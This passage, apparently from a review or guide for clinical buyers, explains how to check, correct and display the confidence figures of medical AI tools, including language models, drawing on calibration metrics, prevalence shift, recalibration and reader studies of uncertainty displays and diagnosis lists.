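Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, ignoring its direction and weighting each group by its share of the cases:

ECE = (0.1 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.2 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.10) + (0.3 × 0.15) = 0.08

The largest gap is in the bottom row, where doctors are most likely to act without a second thought. If 95% of those 300 answers were right, 15 would be wrong, but 60 are. The average error of 8 points doesn't show this, so it is worth asking a vendor for the whole table.

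ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the cases. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that in wide groups, figures that are too high and too low can cancel out. Narrow groups contain too few cases, which adds noise. This noise makes the usual estimate come out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, according to *V-ECE* (2026). Comparing two tools by ECE is fair only if both are tested on the same cases with the same grouping.

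### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

The invented tool was right in 720 of 1,000 cases, so its accuracy is 72%. If it had displayed "72%" every time, its ECE would have been zero, but the figure would have been useless for telling a safe answer from a doubtful one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as an example of why calibration alone isn't enough.

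The constant figure cannot rank patients. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher figure than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Dividing every probability by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged because the order of the patients stays the same.

ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, ranks patients by risk well but is badly calibrated. Van Calster's group tested it on 894 women and found an AUROC of 0.91. Its probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 of the women had cancer. Its estimates were too low across almost the whole range. Surgeons often use 10% as the threshold for more extensive surgery, so a woman whose real risk is above 10% could get an estimate below it and a smaller operation than she needs.

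Risk estimates that are too high lead to overtreatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk with almost equal AUROCs, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At a treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206. A buyer who compared only the AUROCs would have slightly preferred the model that selects nearly twice as many men for treatment. Buyers can easily make this mistake because studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery.

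Calibration matters less if clinicians never see the tool's confidence score. A hospital that only uses the score to send the least certain cases to a senior doctor needs it to rank cases well by certainty, and can set the cut-off from its own data. But if the screen shows "80%", the tool has to be right in about 80% of such cases.

### The effect of a new hospital

Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of patients who have the condition) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of those who don't). Hospital A treats a high-risk population in which 20% have the condition. At Hospital B, 2% do. For every 1,000 patients:

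| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Flagged patients who have the condition | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |
| Patients classified correctly | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

If the display at Hospital A correctly gives flagged patients a 69% chance and Hospital B installs it unchanged, Hospital B's doctors will see "69%" for patients whose real chance is 16%. Hospital B might not notice the error, because the tool's accuracy is 90% at both hospitals (last row).

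The same correction works for a tool that gives a different probability to each patient. It uses odds, which are p / (1 − p):

odds at B = odds at A × (odds of the condition at B / odds of the condition at A)

Here the ratio in brackets is (0.02 / 0.98) / (0.20 / 0.80), or about 0.08. Figures carried over from A then translate as follows:

| Figure carried over from A | Real chance at B |
|---|---|
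| 50% | 8% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 95% | 61% |

This assumes that patients with the condition get the same spread of scores from the tool in both hospitals, and likewise patients without it. If B sees milder or earlier cases, sensitivity will probably fall too and the correction won't be enough.

*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a Google dermatology model tested on patients from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. On photographs taken by clinicians, the model's top three diagnoses included the reference diagnosis in 74% of cases. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of conditions in the development data, the rate rose to 84%, so the different mix accounted for the drop of about ten points in the new setting.

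### Patients the average hides

#### Small subgroups

A tool can be calibrated overall but overconfident for one group and underconfident for another. If it reports 80% confidence for equal numbers of men and women and is right for 90% of the men and 70% of the women, its overall accuracy is 80% and it appears perfectly calibrated. Checking each subgroup separately would expose the error, but subgroups often have too few patients for a reliable check. If the tool was right for 16 of 20 pregnant patients for whom it reported 80% confidence, its observed accuracy is exactly 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives a minimum of 500 cases to reliably detect a calibration error of 10% and 10,000 to detect one of 2%.

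#### Unusual cases

Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list and gives each option a probability. On 172 Spanish specialty-exam questions it was almost perfectly calibrated, and answers to which it gave at least 90% were right 98.5% of the time. On 52 case descriptions, mostly of rare diseases and conditions that resemble them, its average confidence was 66% and its accuracy 50%. Only 13 answers reached 90% confidence, and two of them were wrong. That is too few to say how unreliable such answers are, but the exam result clearly didn't carry over to harder cases in the same specialty. (At least one sepsis model has also done worse in complex cases.)

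Another 18 cases had no correct diagnosis on the list. Six of the nine model set-ups still gave at least one wrong answer a confidence of 90% or more. Adding "None of the above" helped little, and GPT-6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, never chose it. The same problem would arise if a patient had a torn aorta and the tool listed only heart and lung conditions, because it would have to divide its 100% among wrong answers.

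#### Drift

Calibration can deteriorate after a successful check because referral patterns, treatments, admission policies and the share of patients who have the condition all change. The developers of the main cardiac surgery scores periodically re-estimate them for this reason. With language models, the software can also change. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) warn in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* that an update without fresh validation can move a model away from the guidelines it was tested against. An unchanged model can also go out of date and recommend treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

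#### Disagreement about the right answer

All these checks need a correct answer to compare with, and experts may not agree on one. In Rikhye's 2024 preprint of the dermatology study, all three dermatologists on the reference panel disagreed with one another in about 41% of the clinic cases. The AI's top three diagnoses included the panel's leading diagnosis in 63% of those cases, compared with 82% where the panel was unanimous. Individual dermatologists did no better than the AI on the disputed cases. In those cases, a "right" diagnosis is little more than one that matches the panel's combined votes, so the meaning of a confidence figure is also vague. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) found that experts often differ from one another more than AI models differ from the expert consensus.

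Answer keys also go out of date. GPT-6 Sol's only error on the rheumatology exam was on a 2011–2012 question about preventing hip fractures, and the official answer may no longer reflect current practice.

### Language models' stated confidence

The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. Two sets of tests from autumn 2026 did this with GPT-6 Sol. The first three rows come from Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, and the last two from the rheumatology study:

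| Questions | Number | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Accuracy of answers stated at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-style medical exam, some questions unanswerable | 1,373 | 83% | 97% | 86% |
| Research questions about abstracts | 500 | 78% | 92% | 86% |
| Difficult published cases | 915 | 82% | 91% | 91% |
| Rheumatology exam (English version) | 172 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Rare rheumatology cases | 52 | 77% | 81% | 100% (23 answers) |

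The same model could be almost perfectly calibrated or 14 points overconfident, depending on the questions. No single correction would fix both.

The first row is less damning than it looks, because GPT-6 Sol was right 95% of the time on questions with an ordinary correct answer. About three quarters of its 237 errors came from the 277 questions where the correct response was "None of the above" or "I don't know". It chose "I don't know" for under 9% of the questions that called for it, though no one had told it that some might be unanswerable. It stated a confidence of at least 90% for 180 of the 237 errors. These results are still relevant to patient care, because a real patient whose record lacks the crucial finding resembles those 277 questions more than a well-formed exam item.

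The model may also do worse on real patients than it did in the table's results, because most of the test material was already public and may have been in its training data.

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six somewhat older models on 2,000 exam questions each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.06, and GPT-4o the highest, 0.127. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. Averaged over the models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of that spread is probably noise because each specialty had only 100 questions, but an overall figure could easily hide poor calibration in one specialty.

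The results were worse when models had to interpret electrocardiograms. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested two models on detecting heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. Gemini's average stated confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. For ChatGPT, the averages were 75.1% and 72.7%. A doctor who saw "93%" beside Gemini's diagnosis of a heart attack would learn almost nothing about whether the diagnosis was right.

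Developers can also estimate confidence by running the model several times on the same case and counting how often the answers agree. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, agreement separated right from wrong diagnoses better than the probability the model assigned to its own words (AUROC 0.860 against 0.747). But a model can repeat the same mistake. In the rheumatology study, a model called Clef gave identical answers in all three runs and got 21 of the 52 cases wrong. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared methods of estimating confidence across specialties and question types and found none that worked well in all of them.

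### Checking and correcting the figure locally

A hospital can check and correct the figure in five steps:

1. Run the tool silently on consecutive patients and store every figure with the model's version number. If clinicians see the advice, they may prevent the event it predicts, and a correct warning will look like a false alarm.
2. Establish what each patient had, including those the tool considered low-risk. Where experts have to judge, record how often they disagree.
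3. Build the reliability table, or plot it with confidence intervals. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. At 20% prevalence that takes about 1,000 patients, and at 2% about 10,000, so a small hospital may need to pool data with similar ones.
4. Recalibrate if the figures are off, and test the result on patients who were not used to calculate the correction.
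5. Repeat the check for subgroups chosen in advance, then at regular intervals and after every model update.

A common way to recalibrate is to fit a straight line to the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). For the invented tool with the ECE of 0.08, a line that fits reasonably well is:

new log-odds = 0.35 + 0.37 × stated log-odds

Recalibration changes a stated 95% to 81%, 85% to 73% and 55% to 60%, all close to the observed rates. It keeps the patients in the same order, so it can't fix a tool that ranks them badly. If the tool gives the same figure to patients with a heart attack and patients with a torn aorta, their corrected figures will also be the same.

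Hospitals without enough confirmed outcomes can start with a method that needs less data. Rikhye and colleagues describe options ranging from adjusting the confidence figures for the expected local mix of conditions to retraining the model's final layer on extra examples of rare conditions.

The checks also have to continue after launch. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* examined a tool already in use at Mount Sinai in New York. It looked for changes in calibration among subgroups since the tool's introduction and tested a recalibrated version.

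### Stating where the figure does not hold

Some gaps will remain after all this, and clinicians need to know about them. For the chest-pain tool, a statement might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

> "80%" is the estimated chance that this patient is having a heart attack. We checked these estimates on 2,600 adults who came to this emergency department with chest pain between January and June 2026. Of the 412 patients given an estimate of 75–85%, 321 (78%) were having a heart attack. The estimate is too high when the pain spreads to the back. Of the 31 patients with this symptom who were given 75% or more, 17 were having a heart attack. We have not checked the estimates in pregnant patients or in patients transferred from other hospitals. These results apply to version 4.1 of the model. We will repeat the check in January 2027.

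The statement specifies the event, patients, dates and version, and gives counts that a sceptical doctor can judge. "Use with caution in atypical presentations" would give the doctor nothing to act on. How clinicians react to percentages and whether they read such warnings are separate questions.

If the statement is missing, the doctor of the man with the torn aorta sees "80%" and has no reason to doubt it applies to him. Among patients with his symptom, the real rate is nearer 55%, and some of the others may also have a torn aorta. A scan before the first dose of blood thinners is an obvious precaution at 55% but easier to skip at 80%. The hospital wouldn't see the danger in its summary figures either, because 31 patients out of 2,600 would change the overall ECE by less than 0.01.

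## Showing uncertainty to the clinician

After checking its tool's figures, a hospital still has to decide how to display them. The developer of the chest-pain tool could show the doctor "80%", the word "probable", an orange light or no sign of uncertainty. The underlying estimate is the same in each case, but the doctor needs to know different things to read each display correctly.

### The forms and what they require of the reader

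| Form | Example for the chest-pain patient | What the doctor has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Heart attack: 80%" | About one in five patients given this figure has something else, provided the tool is well calibrated |
| Range | "55% (38–71%)" | The range shows how precisely the hospital knows the rate for such patients, not the best and worst case for this man |
| Words | "Probable heart attack" | What the developer meant by "probable", which one doctor may read as 60% and another as 90% |
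| Colour | An orange light | Where the cut-offs lie, and whether the colour rates the patient's danger or the advice |
| General accuracy record | "This tool is right in 78% of cases" | The figure is an average and stays the same for easy and hard cases |
| Case-specific warning | "Less reliable when pain spreads to the back" | Whether the warning applies to this patient, and what to check if it does |
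| Declining to answer | "No assessment for this patient" | The tool's silence is not evidence that the patient is well |

At the invented hospital, 17 of 31 patients with pain spreading to the back had heart attacks, and the range in the table is the 95% confidence interval for that proportion. Displaying only "54.8%" would be arithmetically correct but would suggest that the hospital knows the rate far more precisely than it does.

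The same colour can mean opposite things in two products. In Penda's AI Consult, red means that the clinician's plan may have a serious problem, so the clinician should pay more attention to the advice. In the trial described next, red means that the advice itself is doubtful. A doctor who uses both kinds of tool could easily confuse the two meanings.

A general accuracy record can't help the doctor tell good advice from bad, because it is the same for every case. To help with that, the display has to show more uncertainty when the advice is more likely to be wrong.

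### A track record and a traffic light

Qazi's group, whose 2025 trial measured the damage from planted errors, then tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI judged six written cases. They could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each case, and three of the six recommendations contained a deliberate, clinically significant error. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light.

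Physicians with the two additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A gain of 1.4 points would hardly justify building the display, while a gain of 13.9 points would be about as large as the drop in scores that the planted errors caused in the 2025 trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The plan registered for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gives the rules for the light. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average of the three ratings set the colour:

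- red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy
- orange if it was above that accuracy but below 100%
- green only at 100%, with the standard safety warning still on the screen.

Averaging can hide disagreement between models. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 80% and the three models' ratings are 100%, 100% and 50%. The average is 83%, so the light is orange, just as it would be if all three ratings were 95%. A developer more concerned about missed errors could set the colour by the lowest rating instead, but this would cause more false alarms.

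#### Why the two parts cannot be separated

Both additions appeared together when a physician opened the recommendation, and no group saw only one. The traffic light may have directed physicians to the three bad recommendations, or the accuracy record may have made them more sceptical of all six, with the light contributing nothing. A trial with four groups (neither addition, the record only, the light only, both) would distinguish between these explanations.

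The answer matters because general scepticism pays off in a test where half the advice is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raises scores by 20 points on cases with wrong advice and lowers them by 5 on cases with right advice. The average change is then:

- half the advice wrong: 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 5 = +7.5 points
- a tenth of the advice wrong: 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 points

The first result looks just like the trial's, and the second is what a hospital with a fairly accurate tool would get from the same display. In this example, a light that changed physicians' behaviour only when the advice was wrong would still help by 2 points at the lower error rate. A vendor that cites the trial should therefore be able to show separate results for right and wrong advice from its own product.

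#### Checking models that share the error

This kind of light works only if the checking models detect the mistake. If three models each miss 20% of the tool's errors independently, all three miss the same error 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time, or once in 125 errors. If they always miss the same errors, all three miss one in five.

Different models are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Developers train them on much of the same text, so they may repeat the same outdated guideline or miss the same rare disease. They also read the same patient record. If nobody recorded that a man's pain spreads to his back, three models will all rate a heart attack as likely. The doctor will find their agreement more reassuring than one model's opinion, even though it is based on no more information.

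The checking models probably had an easier task in the trial than they would in practice, because the researchers introduced the errors on purpose. GPT-5.1 could fairly easily give a low rating to a planted error in a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation. On a ward, it would be rating its own mistakes, and whatever led it to the wrong diagnosis could also lead it to approve that diagnosis. The trial is therefore better evidence of how physicians respond to such a light than of how often the light would be right.

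Buyers can test whether the checking models miss the tool's errors by collecting cases where the tool was wrong and counting how many the checking models passed. Developers can reduce these shared errors by having each checking model diagnose the patient before it sees the recommendation, since GPT-4 in the Everett trial drifted toward diagnoses it had been shown. A fixed rule, such as asking about the aorta whenever chest pain spreads to the back, also helps because it fails for different reasons than a language model does.

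### Probabilities with and without an explanation

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested whether showing probabilities protects people from wrong advice, and whether it still does when an explanation is added. They recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, then saw advice from ChatGPT-4o and divided the points again. The payment scheme rewarded honest probabilities. The advice was right in about 73% of cases.

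The researchers randomly assigned the students to one of four displays. Definite advice named one diagnosis. Probabilistic advice spread the tool's confidence over several, for example 60% for one diagnosis, 30% for a second and 10% for a third. Each came either alone or with the clinical reasons for it. The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis after seeing the advice:

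| Display | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Definite, no explanation | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| Probabilities, no explanation | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Definite, with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities, with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

When the advice was wrong, students who saw only probabilities gave the correct diagnosis 8 percentage points more often than students who saw only a definite answer. Adding an explanation to the probabilities removed most of that advantage. Khanna and colleagues suggest that students discount uncertain advice when it stands alone but find it convincing when it comes with a plausible explanation.

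They also estimated how accurate each student thought the tool was, based on how far the student's judgement moved. After wrong advice given as bare probabilities, students treated the tool as more accurate than it was in 64% of decisions. When the probabilities came with an explanation, the share was 76%, almost the same as for definite advice. Many products combine a percentage with written reasons, so this result is a problem for designers who expect the percentage to limit how much the reasons sway users.

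Bare probabilities didn't improve the overall average, because students also gave less weight to right advice. With a tool that is right 73% of the time, both unexplained displays average about 68%. Bare probabilities would do better overall only if the tool were wrong in more than about 30% of cases. This comparison may be too harsh on bare probabilities, because a student who assigns the right diagnosis a probability of 86% instead of 89% would probably treat the patient the same way.

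The protection was weak in any case. Students who started with the correct diagnosis gave it 80% on average before they saw wrong advice. Across both formats, they gave it 36% after wrong advice without an explanation and 21% after wrong advice with one.

The result is hard to interpret because the probabilistic display named other diagnoses, while the definite display named only one. Some students may have recovered because they saw the correct diagnosis on the list rather than because of the percentages. The paper's figures also disagree in places (the gain from explanations when the advice is right is 4.3 points in the abstract and 6.3 in a table), so differences of a point or two mean little. Experienced doctors might also be less likely than the students to abandon a correct diagnosis.

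### Tools that decline to answer

If a tool is likely to be wrong about a patient, the developer can have it give no advice. Researchers call this selective prediction or deferral. Developers often estimate its benefit by assuming that clinicians who get no advice will decide as they would without the tool.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided which of three causes each patient had (pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) and which treatments to give. A patient could have more than one cause. Everyone first judged three cases alone. For the next six cases, one group saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for every condition. The other group saw the same scores, except that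 the wrong ones were replaced with the words "the model defers to you".

This table covers only the conditions on which the AI was wrong, apart from a few correct scores that the researchers withheld for realism:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Score withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

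Withholding wrong scores brought unneeded treatment back to the level without AI but did not reduce missed treatment, which stayed about 11 points higher than when clinicians worked alone. Some clinicians probably took the lack of a pneumonia score as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia. They may also have concentrated on the conditions that still had a score. Before starting, everyone in this group had to tick a box confirming that, when no score was shown, the tool might or might not have classified the patient as having the condition, and that they should make their own assessment. This confirmation was evidently not enough to prevent the additional missed treatment.

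The conditions favoured deferral because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and withheld every wrong score. Only about 11% of the scores they withheld were correct. A real tool would have to use its own confidence to estimate which scores are wrong, so it would let some errors through and withhold more good advice. On the other hand, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the later decline.

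Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Clinicians may learn from experience what a deferral means, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare such subgroups reliably. Training is still worth trying.

The wording of a deferral also matters. Suppose the chest-pain tool shows "heart attack: likely", "pneumonia: unlikely" and, for aortic dissection, "the model defers to you". A hurried doctor could read the last line as nothing to worry about. A message such as "Not assessed. This tool cannot rule out a torn aorta. Does the pain spread to the back?" is harder to misread that way, although nobody seems to have tested such a message against a plain deferral.

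### Reader studies that measured accuracy

A clean test of a displayed percentage would show the same cases to similar clinicians with and without the percentage, and change nothing else. Two breast imaging studies come close but also change other things.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, classify ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked first alone, then with the AI's answer, then with its probability for each class, and then with the suspected tumour marked on the image. The AI was correct about 81% of the time.

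Clinicians trusted the AI's advice less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide when they saw a highest probability under 90% than when they saw no figure. This is a sensible response to doubt, but the drops in trust and agreement were only 0.16 and 0.19 points on a five-point scale. Showing a figure of 90% or more did not significantly change trust, although the abstract describes a substantial increase.

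The accuracy results are hard to use. Rezaeian and colleagues report that a 1.5-percentage-point drop in accuracy with high confidence was significant (p = 0.020), but an 8.7-point drop with low confidence was not (p = 0.675). These results are unlikely to both be right, and two entries in the table may have been swapped. The low-confidence images were probably also harder to read, so clinicians would have made more mistakes on them even if no percentage had been shown. Rezaeian and colleagues attribute the 1.5-point drop to over-reliance on a confident tool, which is possible, but their experiment provides little evidence for it.

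In an earlier mammography study, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), four radiologists judged 200 suspicious breast lesions. Their accuracy was 75.0% without help, 75.3% with a heatmap, and 77.8% when they also saw the AI's answer and its certainty. Because the answer and its certainty appeared together, this small gain could have come from the answer alone. All four said that the certainty influenced whether they trusted the AI, and they reported changing their minds when it reached 70–80% and the heatmap looked plausible.

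### Confidence, trust and speed

Most other studies report how clinicians felt about a display or how quickly they worked. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI image reader with 116 clinicians who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The clinicians saw only the AI's diagnosis in one phase, and in a later phase they also saw its explanation and how certain it was.

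When clinicians could see how certain the AI was, they rated their confidence in their own diagnosis at 7.82 out of 10 when it was sure and 7.69 when it was not. Without the display, their ratings for the same two sets of images were 7.54 and 7.47. The display widened the gap by about 0.06 points, too little to matter to a patient. Trust in the AI was almost the same when it was sure (6.95) and unsure (6.96). The clinicians either didn't notice the certainty or didn't use it.

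The doctors responded to the package as a whole. Their confidence and trust both rose in the later phase, but their accuracy barely changed (72.3% before, 73.2% after). Their agreement with the AI's wrong answers rose from 63% to 68%, which could be chance. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this system increases doctors' confidence, even though it hardly improves their accuracy.

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, showed uncertainty as a coloured map instead of a number. Their model outlines infected areas on a scan of the spine to help surgeons plan an operation. It analyses each scan many times with parts of the network randomly switched off, and colours the places where the results vary. Nine physicians each reviewed 30 scans, half of them with the map. With the map, their average trust in the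 outlines was 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2, and they took 38.6 seconds per scan instead of 45.2.

Despite these favorable results, the study did not measure whether physicians found more of the model's mistakes. The researchers had deliberately drawn a third of the scans from those with the poorest outlines. A good uncertainty display should lower trust in these outlines and raise it in the rest, but an average over all the scans can't show whether that happened. The map did not change the outlines, yet physicians rated their quality higher with it (3.7 against 3.4), possibly just because it made the system look more competent.

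The time saved is just as ambiguous. Physicians may have saved it by going straight to the doubtful areas and checking them well, or by no longer checking the areas the map left unmarked. To tell which happened, a study has to count the errors that physicians catch inside and outside the marked areas.

### How a poor display can harm the patient

Many readers will assume there is no doubt if the screen shows no sign of it. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, the tool was 73% accurate, but students who saw only a definite answer behaved as if it were about 90% accurate when its answer was right and 80% accurate when its answer was wrong.

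Replacing the bare answer with a percentage creates a different problem if the figure is more exact than the evidence behind it, because a figure like "83.7%" looks like a measurement. The radiologists who changed their minds at 70–80% were reading the network's own classification scores. If such scores are too high, a model can regularly reach that range while being right less often than the scores suggest. Rounding to the nearest 10%, or giving counts such as "17 of 31 similar patients", makes the limits of the figure easier to see.

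Showing uncertainty can also lead doctors to reject correct advice. Suppose a tool marks 100 suggestions as low confidence and 60 of them are right, while the doctors' own first answers are right for 45 of these patients. Doctors who ignore the marked suggestions and keep their own answers will be wrong about 15 more patients than if they had followed the tool. The mistake is worse with dangerous diseases, because a doctor may need to act on a small probability. A 15% chance of aortic dissection, for example, is high enough to justify a scan, but a display that greys out everything under 50% would make that warning easy to miss. The mark should therefore show the doctor what to check, and the developer should set its cut-off separately for each disease according to the harm of missing it.

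A green light is risky because it signals that a scan needs no further checking. In the spinal study, about 10% of the scans that the system did not flag had unreliable outlines, and it missed the faulty area in one of five obvious failures. Duan and colleagues propose sending unflagged scans on to automatic measurement and surgical planning, and requiring a senior doctor's review only for flagged scans. That would save time on most patients, but those with unflagged errors would have less protection than they have now. A hospital that uses such a light should have someone regularly review a random sample of green cases without seeing the colour, because once staff stop checking these cases, nobody else is likely to find the errors.

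## Showing alternative diagnoses and treatments

A display of alternatives adds other plausible diagnoses or treatments to the AI's suggestion. A percentage beside "heart attack" shows the doctor how far to trust that diagnosis, but not what else could be wrong with the patient.

The usual argument for listing alternative diagnoses is that a single answer encourages premature closure, which means ending the search for a diagnosis as soon as one fits. If the screen shows only "heart attack" for a man with chest and back pain, the doctor has little reason to look for a diagnosis that would also explain the back pain. If the screen also shows "aortic dissection", the doctor at least has to decide against it.

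Software can also suggest diagnoses that the doctor would not remember. *A Novel Use of an Electronic Differential Diagnosis Generator* points out that these tools typically list many more diagnoses than clinicians do, because they don't depend on one person's training, experience or recall.

Both arguments assume that doctors who see a list will weigh everything on it. The experiments give only patchy support for that.

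### Five diagnoses or one line of reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Philipp Spitzer and colleagues compared a list of possible diagnoses with two other formats. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each from a *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their own diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the five most likely diagnoses in order with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

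| Format | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | 95% confidence interval | How often GPT-4 was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 | 75% |
| Five diagnoses | +2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 | 65% in first place, 80% anywhere on the list |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 | 80% |

Only the reasoning format clearly beat working without AI. It also beat the list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3).

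The last column shows why this comparison is biased against the list format. The researchers prompted GPT-4 separately for each format and kept its errors. A radiologist who always copied the first diagnosis would have scored 80% with the reasoning and 65% with the list. This 15-point gap is larger than the one the experiment found, so the difference in the accuracy of the advice could explain the whole result.

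#### Attempts to separate format from accuracy

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways, with opposite results. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning format still had about 2.8 times the list's odds of a correct answer. But they usually counted a list as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on it. If they did so here, the adjustment treated a list that ranked the wrong diagnosis first as equal to reasoning that reached the right one.

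The other check kept only the cases where GPT-4's output was right in every format or wrong in every format. The gap then disappeared, with accuracy at 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. Most of these cases were easy, though, which left little room for accuracy to differ between formats.

Two further adjustments are harder to interpret. After controlling for the radiologists' experience and skills, the paper reports a gap of only 3.9 points between the reasoning and list formats, which could be due to chance. But the same passage gives the same figure, 7.0 points, for two different comparisons, so the 3.9 may be the list's lead over no AI. If so, the gap between the two formats was still about 11 points. Controlling for decision time and how much the radiologists wrote cut the reasoning format's lead over a single diagnosis to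 2.5 points and put the list 4.8 points below no AI. But the format itself affects both, so this adjustment can remove part of the format's effect.

#### When the first diagnosis was wrong

The radiologists' responses to errors raise more concern about lists. When GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists with the list gave that diagnosis as their own in 63% of decisions if the explanation was correct and 80% if it was not. With the other two formats, they followed wrong diagnoses 25–31% of the time. The errors differed between formats (the list's first entry was wrong in seven cases and the reasoning in four), so the list's errors may have been more convincing.

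One of the cases was a 59-year-old woman with a painful blind eye and tumours in her liver and spine. She had a melanoma of the eye. GPT-4 reached that diagnosis in its reasoning but left it off its list, which gave metastatic carcinoma, orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumour, orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis. A radiologist could weigh all five and still never consider melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues call this an illusion of completeness. They cite research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. It suggests that the more causes a diagram lists, the less likely people are to think of a missing one. A list can therefore cause a form of premature closure, in which the doctor stops searching at the last entry.

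The lower entries also contributed less than readers might expect from their number. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer models, measures this with a "rescue rate", which is the share of cases with a wrong first answer in which the right one appears lower on the list. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases. The right diagnosis was second on its list in three of them, a rescue rate of 43%, and was never third, fourth or fifth.

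### Lists for emergency patients and skin lesions

Software that lists diagnoses is much older than language models. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) is a review that covered 36 articles. Isabel Pro, the most accurate tool in that review, later went through a trial with real patients.

Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, studied 1,204 adults who came to four Swiss emergency departments with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. Each department alternated between periods with and without the diagnostic support system. When the system was in use, a junior doctor took the history, examined the patient, entered the findings and got a list of possible diagnoses.

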